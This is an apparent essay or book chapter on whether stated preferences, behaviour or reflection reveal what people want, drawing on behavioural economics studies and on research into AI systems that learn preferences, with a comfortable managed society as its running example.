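Three changes to the experiment would help to separate the explanations:

| Change | If distance explains the gap | If temptation does | If love of variety does |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose only one film, for next week | Demanding films stay popular | Demanding films stay popular | Light films become popular again |
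| People first read a detailed account of next week's evening, including how tired they will be | More people choose light films | Little change | Little change |
| People may make next week's choice binding | Few want to | Some want to | Few want to |

The results in the table are predictions, and they assume that people know themselves fairly well. A person who doesn't expect to be tempted won't ask for a binding choice, so a lack of interest in one wouldn't rule out temptation.

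The same changes would work for a survey about a comfortable managed future. A researcher could describe an ordinary weekday in it, including the commute, the meals and what happens when somebody falls ill. If many people who had rejected the society in outline accepted it after reading this description, distance would explain much of their refusal. But the details might put some of them off, as with Karnofsky's utopias.

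### Wanting things other than happiness

What people say sometimes differs from what they choose because they are answering two different questions. For example, people might say in a survey that they expect to be happier with an easier job, but take a harder one because they also want things other than happiness.

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) studied how often the option people think they would choose differs from the one they think would make them happier. The study surveyed 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a representative American telephone survey, and 633 Cornell University students. Respondents read about pairs of options and said which they thought they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. One pair was an $80,000 job that allowed seven and a half hours of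 sleep a night and a $140,000 job with unusual hours that allowed six.

The answers matched in 83% of cases. For the two jobs, they differed for 13% of the patients, 8% of the telephone respondents and 24% of the students. Nearly all of these people expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money. Among the students, the frequency of such reversals depended heavily on what they were choosing between:

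| Choice | Answers differed | Most common reversal |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 5% | None stood out |
| Going home to family or saving the airfare | 17% | Happier at home, would save the money |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 25% | Happier at the sociable one, would choose the selective one |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 38% | Happier following the passion, would choose the career |

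(These percentages leave out students who thought that both options would make them equally happy.)

Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit as a check on their method, since only enjoyment should affect that choice. They based the other three choices in the table on decisions that students named as important in their own lives. Happiness therefore seems to be a good guide to small choices and a worse one to choices that shape a life, as choosing a society would.

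The students also rated how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life, on the same seven-point scale they used for happiness. A one-point rise in expected happiness went with a rise of 0.46 points on a six-point scale of how firmly they would choose the option. With happiness held fixed, a one-point rise in sense of purpose added 0.12, control over one's life 0.08, the family's happiness 0.08, social status 0.06, and physical comfort 0.04. After a correction for measurement error, the effect of comfort was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the other four still were.

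Comfort could still matter by making people happier. An earlier version of the paper, *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), separates the two ways in which something like comfort can influence a choice:

total effect = direct effect + effect through happiness

Leaving happiness out of the calculation gives the total effect, and holding it fixed gives the direct effect. For purpose, the total effect is 0.21 and the direct effect is 0.12, so 0.09 comes through happiness. For comfort, they are 0.09 and 0.04, so about half of its modest appeal comes from the happiness people expect from it. If Scitovsky is right that uninterrupted comfort becomes boring, people who learned this would lose one of their two reasons for wanting it. Nearly all of the effect of status is direct. These figures describe which ratings went together, so treating them as causal effects requires further assumptions.

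In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Many of these respondents would give up happiness for a higher salary, rather than for God and poetry as the Savage does in *Brave New World*, so their choices don't show that people are nobler than hedonists suppose.

The reversals don't seem to be mostly mistakes, either. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about any reversals they had made, only 7% called them a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret them. Asking one person both questions may have exaggerated the difference. The average gap between choice and happiness was 7.4 percentage points when separate groups answered the two questions, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. The size of the reward also affects how many people give conflicting answers. Some of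 the Denver patients chose between being an artist with a lasting legacy who earns $40,000 a year and a commercial artist who earns more but leaves no legacy. Only 3% gave conflicting answers when the commercial artist earned $42,000, but 17% did at $80,000. A survey that tests only one salary difference therefore misses people who would sacrifice happiness for something else on better terms.

These surveys compare two things that people say, but a later study used real decisions. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts. They found that the trade-offs implied by these rankings differed substantially from those implied by how happy the students expected to be. By contrast, *Back to Bentham, Should We?* (2017) reports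 that most people in a large British survey made decisions about working hours that fitted what their reported well-being suggested was best for them. Particular groups differed, for reasons such as poor health or a lack of suitable work. The two findings are compatible if happiness explains most ordinary decisions about working hours but less of a decision that determines a career.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the Cornell students a few questions about whole societies. In one, students compared a world with the expanded political and economic freedoms that women have gained and a world without them. Some chose the world with these freedoms even though they expected to be less happy in it, and they significantly outnumbered those who chose the world without them despite expecting to be less happy there. This was only a pilot, and most people in these surveys chose the option they thought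 would make them happier. Even so, a person can sincerely say that she would be happier in the World State and that she wouldn't live there.

### Happiness against health

Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) posed the conflict more directly in *Better the devil you know*. They had about 4,000 people in Britain and the United States choose between two lives of equal length, one in which "you feel happy" but have poor physical health and one in which you have excellent health but don't feel happy. Other versions replaced happiness with life satisfaction or doing worthwhile things. Respondents split about evenly between health and these kinds of well-being.

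Respondents' own circumstances had a large influence on their choices. Healthier people were more likely to choose the healthy life, and happier people the happy one. Half the respondents had first read that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This made them slightly more likely to choose the happy life, but their own health mattered much more. Choosing for a friend also made respondents more likely to choose the happy life, by a similarly small amount. Perhaps people really value what they already have, or perhaps they find it hard to imagine being happy while ill and a short text can't change that.

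If this pattern carries over to societies, people choosing between comfort and freedom would tend to choose whichever they already have. A survey taken today would then partly measure how comfortable and free its respondents are.

An earlier survey of 13,000 people by Adler and colleagues seems to conflict with the preference for money among Benjamin's respondents. Most people in it preferred a life described as high in well-being to one described as high in income but low in well-being. But someone who chooses $140,000 and six hours of sleep may expect to be only slightly less happy. She would refuse the money if she expected the choice to make her miserable.

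### Temptation

If people choose comfort because it tempts them, some of them should try to restrain themselves. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants received an app that let them set daily time limits on their other apps, though they weren't paid to do so. A new limit took effect the next day, so participants set it before facing the temptation it applied to.

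People with access to the limits spent about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, less on social media, web browsers and YouTube. Someone who fully endorsed their phone use would have no reason to restrict it, so the people who cut back had probably been using their phones more than they wanted to on reflection. Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate allows for people who underestimate their self-control problems, but it depends on the model, whereas the 16% reduction was measured directly.

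Even at the higher figure, temptation explains less than a third of social media use. Critics of comfort exaggerate when they say that people scroll only because they can't help it, as do defenders who treat every minute as a free choice.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people to use these apps less for about three weeks. Participants kept using them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. This fits Scitovsky's worry that comfort goods create dependence.

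Benjamin and colleagues used a simpler test for temptation. They asked people what they would choose and then what they would want themselves to choose, and the answers differed in 28% of cases. A person who expects to take the well-paid job but wishes she wouldn't has what philosophers call a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. But temptation doesn't explain away the importance of purpose and control, because those results remained when the researchers left these cases out and also when they used what people wished they would choose.

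The equivalent test in *Brave New World* would be to let the World State's citizens set a limit on how much soma they can take tomorrow. Hardly anyone would set one, because the state has taught them since childhood that "a gramme is better than a damn". People who don't want to limit themselves may endorse their habits, or somebody may have shaped what they endorse.

### What everyone else is doing

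People may also choose something they would rather nobody had. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 working paper, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually conclude that the platforms were making their users considerably better off.

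The researchers then asked each student about a deactivation that would also include the other students at her university. On average, users would have paid $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

These valuations are consistent. If everyone leaving is worth $0 to an average user, the present situation is worth −$28, because she would pay $28 to have everyone leave. Leaving alone is worth −$28 − $59 = −$87, because she would need to be paid $59 to do it.

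| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone stays | −$28 | −$10 |
| She leaves and the others stay | −$87 | −$57 |

She stays on TikTok because leaving alone is the worst of the three outcomes. She would want $59 to leave, and most of that would make up for being left out. An observer who sees only that she stays and would want $59 to leave will wrongly think that TikTok improves her life.

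The figures are averages, so some students presumably enjoy TikTok and would miss it even if everybody left. Some of the $28 may also reflect a wish to help other people with their habits. A four-week break with one's whole university might be fun in a way a permanent one wouldn't be.

A comfortable managed society could spread in the same way. Suppose a company offers to run the meals, leisure and social lives of a town's residents. Each person who joins leaves one fewer person outside to cook or play football with, and eventually the last few residents join to avoid being alone. Everyone has chosen the service and nobody would leave it by themselves, yet all of them might have paid to stop it from opening. Whether the service looks popular therefore depends on whether residents are asked if they would leave or if they wish it had never come.

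People can also choose less comfort than they would like because their choices depend on what others do. A lottery winner who keeps her job for the companionship might happily vote for a shorter working week for everyone, since her colleagues would then have more free time too.

Researchers can test for this by asking each person to choose twice, once for herself alone and once for everybody. *Brave New World* describes a case in between, in which the World State sends its misfits to islands. Mustapha Mond calls this exile a reward because an exile will meet the most interesting people in the world. A citizen who would never leave London by herself might gladly go to an island full of people like her.

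### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

All these tests add evidence, but observation has a limit, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in a 2018 paper about how a machine might learn what people want by watching them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) summarises the result as showing that observation can't reveal both a person's preferences and how rational she is unless the observer makes normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about how she ought to choose or what is good for her.

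Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as the product of two things. One is a reward function R, which records how much she values each outcome. The other is a planner p, which turns those values into actions, with whatever mistakes she is prone to. If π stands for everything she would do in every possible situation, the observer is trying to solve

p(R) = π

for both p and R when he knows only π. The equation has far too many solutions. For any reward function at all, there is some planner that produces exactly the behaviour he sees, even if it is only a planner that ignores her values and does π regardless.

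The woman with the book and the series shows the problem. Suppose that she watches the series every night. Here are three accounts of why:

| Account | Value of the series | Value of the book | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves the series | 5 | 3 | She picks whatever she values most |
| She is a tempted reader | 3 | 5 | She adds 4 points to anything enjoyable right now, then picks the highest total |
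| She is perverse | −5 | −3 | She picks whatever she values least |

The tempted reader gives the series 3 + 4 = 7 points and the book 5, so she watches the series. The other two women also watch it, so an observer cannot tell the three apart by counting episodes.

He could watch more of her behaviour. If she deletes the app one morning, that seems to support the view that she is a tempted reader. But it also fits the view that she loves the series in the evening and loves deleting apps in the morning, and picks what she values most both times. He could ask her, but saying "I'd rather read" is also part of π, like the rest of her behaviour, and a perverse speaker would say the opposite of what she wants.

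Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same facts by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help us infer what a person wants from what she does. "She always does exactly what she wants" is very simple, and "she always does the opposite of what she wants" is nearly as simple. A true account of a person, with all her particular biases, is probably more complicated than either.

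In practice nobody takes the perverse woman seriously, because people already make the sort of assumption that the result requires. They assume that others generally like what they say they like, that pain is usually bad, and that someone who is exhausted or drunk is more likely to choose badly. These assumptions are reasonable, so the result doesn't make preferences unknowable, but it does mean that someone who says phone use reveals a love of comfort has assumed that phone users don't make mistakes. Allcott and colleagues also assume that a person setting tomorrow's limit is a better judge than the same person with the phone in her hand. Some people might reject that assumption because, as Franklin and colleagues point out, a person may feel that her true preferences come out in emotional moments, not calm ones.

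### Software that learns from words or from behaviour

Companies face a practical version of this problem when they build software to recommend videos, order posts or act on someone's behalf. According to Franklin and colleagues, recommendation systems have largely stopped using people's ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. That is a good reason if the aim is prediction, but it gives no reason to think that the recommendations are what people want. Franklin and colleagues also warn that recommendations can change people's tastes, so later clicks may partly reflect what the system has already shown them.

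Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what people say they want with what they react to in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of about 800 Twitter users in 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts largely by how likely people were to react to them. The researchers asked each user which posts she wanted to see, both from the top of her algorithmic feed and from the newest posts by accounts she followed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political ones. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed.

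Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and the hostility towards political opponents. But it may have shown people fewer posts from the other side, which would be a drawback of following stated preferences.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about behaviour. In their experiment, 267 Americans each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions telling an AI system how to choose for them. One copy of the system, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, received only the choices, and another received only the instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new problems.

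The copy given the person's choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy given the instructions and 65% for a copy given no information about the person. As few as two well-chosen examples of a person's choices were as useful as the whole set of instructions.

People's difficulty in putting their preferences into words explains most of the gap. When Claude wrote the instructions after looking at a person's choices, accuracy rose to 73%, so words could convey information that people had left out of their own instructions. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one method worked better, only 56% picked it, which isn't reliably better than chance. Choices were often the better guide, but 28% of participants did better with their own instructions.

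The two studies' findings differ partly because they defined success differently. Milli and colleagues checked the algorithm against what users said they wanted, while Ellis and Huang checked theirs against what people went on to choose. If a participant had written that she wanted to take fewer risks than usual, a system that followed her statement would have been marked wrong each time she took a risk anyway. Ellis and Huang recognise this problem and suggest studying cases where people's words and choices differ because they favour the present or want to make a good impression. These motives often affect choices between comfort and effort, but have little effect on choices between lotteries on a screen.

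When a person's written instructions conflicted with their history and the system had both, the result depended on the model. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Someone who asked both models to stop her watching so much television could therefore get different results, even if she gave them the same instructions and history.

Consider a woman who says at lunch that she wants to read that evening, but who usually watches television at nine o'clock. An assistant that learned from her evenings would start the next episode, and one that followed her lunchtime instructions would open the book. The first would score higher if we judged them by what she did at nine o'clock, and the second would score higher if we asked her at lunch. It would be better to let her live with each assistant for a month and then ask which she wanted to keep.

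## Getting people to reflect: procedures and their failures

People can reflect by living with two assistants for a month and then choosing one, but this is slow. Researchers have mostly tried quicker methods. They show a person that her choices break a rule she accepts, ask which of her past choices she would make again, or bring strangers together for a weekend to discuss a question. Anyone who relies on a preference formed by reflection needs to know how the method of reflection could have changed it.

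### Arguing with people about their choices

The oldest experiments of this kind are about gambles. They start from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets. She first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
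| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain, then choose D over C because the odds are nearly the same and D has the bigger prize. But within each pair, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Under the sure-thing principle, outcomes that are the same either way shouldn't affect a choice, so anyone who picks A should also pick C.

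The American statistician Leonard Savage had built a theory of rational choice on this principle, but he broke it himself when he first met the puzzle. He then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

But someone who sticks to A and D has a reasonable reply. If she takes B and draws ticket 1, she will know she gave up a certain million, whereas if she takes D and draws it, she can tell herself she would probably have won nothing anyway. She picks A partly to avoid worry, which is one of the things people want from comfort, and it isn't obvious that a rational person must ignore worry and regret.

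In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether argument would change people's minds. Their participants made choices like these, read an argument for doing the opposite of what they had done, and chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern afterwards. The experiment had only 29 participants and used imaginary money. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people and real incentives, and their participants also often kept to their original choices.

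### Letting people supply the rule

If a participant does give way to an argument from an experimenter, she may only be deferring to an expert. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore asked people which rules they accepted before showing them any conflict. Their procedure had three steps:

1. The participant sees a rule, drawn with coloured circles that stand for unknown gambles. She decides whether to let the rule choose for her or to choose for herself.
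2. She makes 33 choices among gambles, which the researchers picked because people often break the rules when facing them.
3. Each time she has broken a rule that she accepted, she sees the rule and her choices side by side. She may change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it is.

Participants then received real money based on one of their decisions. The study used six rules, which economists call axioms. Under one of them, transitivity, a person who picks A over B and B over C will also pick A over C. The researchers added a reversed version of each rule, such as picking C over A, to catch people who accept whatever they are shown. The 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University. About 85% accepted each original rule, and about 10% accepted each reversed one.

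Accepting a rule didn't help people to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be chance. Here is what they did when they saw the conflicts:

| Response to a conflict | Sensible rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
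| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a sensible rule, they sided with the rule about four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they don't claim that all were.

The conflicts that people left in place are harder to interpret. Some participants were probably tired. In a version where it cost $1 to choose for oneself, people left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise a given rule and 65% at the last. Others may have wanted to keep both the rule and the exception, like someone who believes in punctuality but stays to finish a good conversation.

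The results also depended heavily on the rule. Under one rule, a person who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. People changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with this rule. The most popular rule was never to take a gamble with worse odds of every prize, yet people changed their choices in only 29% of conflicts with it. They may not have seen why their choices broke it.

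An online version with 500 people gave more worrying results. It used a single rule, related to the sure-thing principle, and its reverse. When people's choices conflicted with a rule, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether it was the sensible rule or the reversed one. In conflicts with the sensible rule, people who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. Changing a choice to match a principle is therefore not a reliable sign of careful thought.

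### Do the corrections last?

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, confronted people more gently, without stating any rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, with the same investments described in several ways. For example, a student might see a gamble with two stages, each with a 50% chance, and later the same gamble as a single 25% chance. When her two choices differed, the researchers showed her both, asked whether it made sense to choose differently, and let her change either choice, both or neither.

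Students could also revise pairs of choices that already agreed, which is a good check on whether they were changing their answers just because somebody had asked. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46% of the conflicting pairs but only 1.9% of the others. Over the two sessions, the share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

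But a student could make her choices consistent without getting any closer to what she wants. If she was discovering a lasting preference, her final answers in the two sessions should agree more than her first answers did. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, matching choices rose only slightly, from 72.5% for first answers to 77.7% for final answers, even though most of the conflicts disappeared. Some of the conflicts had also come back by the start of the second session.

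Some students refused to rank the options even after seeing that their choices were circular. The most common explanation, given in 46% of these cases, was "I don't know what I prefer". A survey that forces everyone to accept or reject a comfortable future would not distinguish these people from those who have made up their minds.

Later work suggests that Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion was too general. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about a set of three. They confirm that people want to follow the rules. But their evidence that people see violations as mistakes is good for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the one about a set of three. They suggest that the other four may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when they are looking at one.

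Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, object that Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who never liked the rule. The absurd reversed rules may also have made the sensible ones look better. Herweg and colleagues dropped the reversed rules, let everyone revise everything, and used gambles that give people a reason to break a rule.

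One of their gambles pays €30 with a 20% chance, €9 with a 42% chance and otherwise nothing. The alternative is slightly worse, because it has the same chance of paying €30 but only a 38% chance of paying €9. A single random number decides both gambles, and for one number in five the better gamble pays nothing while the worse one pays €30. Someone who hates the thought of just missing €30 might knowingly take the worse gamble. In an earlier experiment with the same structure and smaller prizes, 42% of people took the worse gamble.

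With these changes, about 70% of the violations that had a clear interpretation were intentional (people kept their choices and rejected the rule), and 30% were mistakes. The two experiments counted different things and used different gambles, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they show that a researcher can get mostly mistakes or mostly deliberate exceptions, depending on whether the choices give people a reason to break the rule. A person who breaks her own rule about independence for an easier life usually has such a reason.

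### Asking which choices people would repeat

João Ferreira, an economist at the University of Southampton, proposes a simpler test. *Which choices merit deference?* opens with the example of a woman called Norah, who chooses an apple to eat in a week's time. A week later, she gets to choose again and takes a Snickers bar. In the experiment behind the example, between 62% and 82% of people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one when it was time to eat, depending on how hungry they were at each choice.

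Economists have suggested two ways to decide which snack is better for Norah, as she herself judges it. One counts only choices that never vary:

x is better than y if she never picks y when x is available

Norah has picked both the apple and the chocolate, so this standard can't rank them for her. The longer we observe someone, the fewer options it can rank, because a single exception is enough to remove a ranking. A woman who reads a book on 300 evenings and watches a series on one has no ranking between the two. The other approach counts only choices made after deliberation, and would rank the apple higher if Norah is impulsive when the chocolate is in front of her.

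Ferreira would ask Norah later which choice she would want herself to make if she faced the situation again. If she says the Snickers, that is a confirmed choice, and an observer should defer to it. Researchers used this question to test for temptation in the survey about jobs and sleep.

Ferreira gives three arguments for deferring to confirmed choices. First, people have some desires they would rather not act on, and asking them is a way to find out which. Second, when people answer, they consider regret and the values they try to live by, both of which affect how well their lives go. Third, respecting someone's authority over her own life means respecting the choices she wants others to respect, which needn't be all of them. The third argument seems the most useful for thinking about managers. On his view, an official may discourage a smoker who wishes she could stop, but has no such reason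 to discourage one who is happy to smoke.

Ferreira accepts that the test can fail because people can lie or be swayed by wording. Inertia is another problem. Benjamin and his co-authors describe a study in which Zhang and Abaluck sat down with older Americans and used an official website to find the cheapest health insurance plan for their prescriptions. Few wanted to switch. Some said a relative had chosen their current plan, while others were satisfied enough and feared that a new plan would be worse in some way they hadn't foreseen. Those who stayed had confirmed their choice, but an observer can't easily tell how many liked their plan and how many disliked the bother of changing it. Not having to reconsider is itself a comfort, so this problem is especially awkward when the choice is between comfort and effort.

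A citizen of the World State in *Brave New World* would confirm her choice to take soma every time she was asked. Ferreira's measure would count soma as good for her, because it covers only what is good for people as they actually judge it. He says this is all he is trying to measure.

The proposal also requires a choice that people have actually made, so for now researchers could use it only on smaller choices. The people who paid nothing to let Pat make their investments could say a month later whether they would want to hand over those decisions again. A user who spent an evening watching videos could say the next morning whether she would want to do the same that night.

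### Deliberating in groups

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a proper chance to consider it. The organisers draw a sample that resembles the population and ask its members for their opinions. The participants then learn about the issue and discuss it in small groups, where they hear arguments from people unlike themselves. Finally, they answer the same questions again. The difference between the two sets of answers is the effect of the whole experience.

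Such polls can change opinions substantially. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas used them to consult customers, and the share who said they would pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four fifths. The customers were only saying what they would pay, but their original answers were probably not very firm if they changed this much in a weekend.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out two limits of the method. Its result is hypothetical, because the public as a whole hasn't deliberated and still holds its original opinion. The participants also choose among options that somebody else has set. If a poll on the World State offered only Mustapha Mond's comfort or the Savage's hardship, its organisers wouldn't learn how people feel about Huxley's co-operative community, however long the participants deliberated.

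Discussion can also make people's answers less independent. Suppose that organisers divide their sample at random into groups of 15, and that after the weekend half of all participants accept a comfortable future. If each person had decided independently, the share accepting would typically differ from 50% by about

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points from group to group. If some groups end up near 10% and others near 90%, much of the result depends on who happened to be in the room. The organisers should then treat each group, and not each person, as one piece of evidence.

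Newer methods let participants write their own opinions. On a platform called Polis, people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software then looks for statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. Revel and Pénigaud report that language models can also ask a person questions about her view and summarise thousands of free-form answers. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had a model draft joint statements for small groups who disagreed about political questions, and participants tended to prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. This shows that a model can write a statement people will endorse, but not that talking to a model helps someone work out what she wants.

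Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool for this purpose, the AI Reflector. It would take in people's considered opinions, in their own words, and report where they agree, where they can't be reconciled, and the reasons and feelings behind them. Each person could then reconsider in light of what others had said. The proposal assumes that models can summarise such opinions faithfully, and Revel and Pénigaud leave this, along with bias in the summaries, to further research. They also insist that the summaries shouldn't bind anyone, and compare them to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing the route.

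This caution matters because a model can also be used in place of reflection. In some of the systems that Revel and Pénigaud review, a language model predicts how each participant would rate a statement she has never seen. Other researchers have suggested simulating whole citizens' assemblies. Even an accurate prediction of what someone would conclude doesn't give her the chance to reach that conclusion herself. Revel and Pénigaud's paper takes its epigraph from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, whose narrator imagines that science has found the formula for all human desires and asks, "Who wants to want according to a little table?" A government that ran on such predictions might satisfy people very efficiently, but it would also be the kind of management that many people say they would refuse.

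### How reflection goes wrong

All these procedures assume that people get closer to what they want by thinking about it. In 1993, Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found a case in which they didn't. They let students choose a poster to take home, and had some of them first write down why they liked or disliked the posters. Those students were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a famous painting, and some weeks later they were less happy with their choice. A likely explanation is that it's easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with, so writing down reasons gave the joke too much weight.

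Giving reasons sometimes helps. Benjamin and his co-authors describe two papers, by Miller and Fagley and by Sieck and Yates, in which people wrote down their reasons before choosing between risky options. This reduced the influence of irrelevant wording, and in one of the experiments removed it. They also note that explaining one's reasoning tends to help with classroom mathematics but can hurt on tasks that depend on non-verbal processing. Giving reasons seems most useful when people can put everything that matters about a choice into words.

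Probably not everything that matters about a way of life can be put into words. It is easier to write "I would lose my freedom" than to describe the pleasure of an ordinary day with nothing to worry about, so writing down reasons could make people too hostile to comfort. It could also make them too receptive to it, if Karnofsky is right that people can't easily list what they value about their present lives. Wilson could detect the problem because his students took a poster home and he could check later how satisfied they were with it, but a researcher who asks about an imaginary society can't do that.

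People can also give reasons for choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe experiments on what they call choice blindness. An experimenter shows a participant two photographs of faces and asks which is more attractive. He then hands her the chosen photograph and asks why she chose it, but on some trials he uses a conjuring trick to give her the other one. In the great majority of these trials, participants didn't notice and justified the wrong face, sometimes with details found only in that photograph. One person mentioned liking the earrings, though the face she had chosen wore none.

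The effect extends beyond photographs to tastes and smells. At a supermarket stall, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then tried their favourite again from a jar with a hidden second compartment that let the experimenters swap in the other option. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and fewer than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

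These invented reasons have lasting effects. When participants saw the same pairs of faces a second time, they repeated their original choice in 93% of the ordinary trials, but in only 56% of those where the experimenter had swapped the photographs. So people came to prefer something partly because they believed they had already chosen it. (Psychologists had claimed for decades that choosing a thing makes people like it more, but Johansson and colleagues accept a recent criticism that the usual method could produce this result through statistical errors alone. The card trick avoids the problem, because nobody chose the face that they later came to prefer.)

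This result is a problem for researchers who confront people with their choices. A participant who reads "you accepted the comfortable future" may start to defend her acceptance, even if she ticked the box half at random. If she then left her choice unchanged, she would be showing loyalty to a record of what she did. People's agreement with the principles they are confronted with can be just as fragile. Johansson and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of people picked preparing their children for life from a long list as the most important thing, while only 4.6% said anything similar in their own words. A researcher who offers "people should choose their own lives" from a list might similarly get agreement from many people who would never have brought it up.

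Even accurate information can distort an answer. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon 2025), participants repeatedly chose between two options that paid real money. One option had six parts (three coins and three coloured boxes), and most people knew exactly what each part was worth. Conlon reminded some of them of the value of one part and told them he had picked it at random. The reminder contained nothing new for most participants, yet it made their choices 69% more sensitive to that part and about 10% less sensitive to each of the others.

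The other option included a lottery, which people thought they had a 27% chance of winning, on average. The true chance was close to 10%. When Conlon told people this, the option became 5 percentage points more popular, because the bad news had reminded them that there was a lottery.

In Conlon's model, a person weights each feature by how much attention she pays to it, from 0 to 1, and the results suggest that a neglected feature counts for roughly nothing:

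perceived value = sum of (attention × true value) over all features

Suppose Anna would value the ease of a comfortable society at 8 and the loss of freedom at −10, so with full attention to both she would reject it, at −2. At first she gives full attention to ease but only half to freedom, and she accepts (8 − 5 = 3). Then she reads a paragraph about freedom that tells her nothing new. Her attention to freedom rises to 1 and her attention to ease drops to 0.7, so she rejects the society (5.6 − 10 = −4.4), and the paragraph has corrected her. Now suppose Beth would value the ease at 10 and the loss of freedom at −8, so with full attention to both she would accept, at 2. If her attention shifts in the same way, she too changes from accepting (10 − 4 = 6) to rejecting (7 − 8 = −1), but the paragraph has misled her. The researcher sees both change their minds after reflection and can't tell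 which of them the paragraph misled.

Conlon suggests a partial remedy: inform one group about one feature and a second group about another, then compare how strongly each group responds to the feature it has just read about. From only the people who had read about a coin, he would have concluded that boxes mattered to them 31% as much as coins. From only those who had read about a box, the figure would have been 147%. The two actually mattered equally, because both were just money, and combining the groups gave an estimate within 11% of the truth. A survey on comfort could give half its respondents a paragraph about freedom and the other half one about ease. The method works only if both paragraphs hold people's attention equally well, which is harder to achieve when they describe a way of life than when they describe a coin.

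### One hundred people consider a comfortable future

The experiments on confronting people with rules are about money. An invented example shows how the same procedure might work for a comfortable managed future, and what could go wrong. A researcher asks 100 people whether they endorse the principle that everyone should choose their own life, and 80 do. She then describes a society whose managers arrange most things for its contented citizens, and 60 people say they would accept a place in it. The two answers seem to conflict for 45 people, who endorse the principle and also accept the society. She shows them both answers and lets them revise. Twenty now reject the society, 10 drop the principle, and 15 change nothing:

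| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse the principle and accept the society | 45 | 15 |
| Accept the society only | 15 | 25 |
| Endorse the principle and reject the society | 35 | 55 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| **Total who reject the society** | **40** | **60** |

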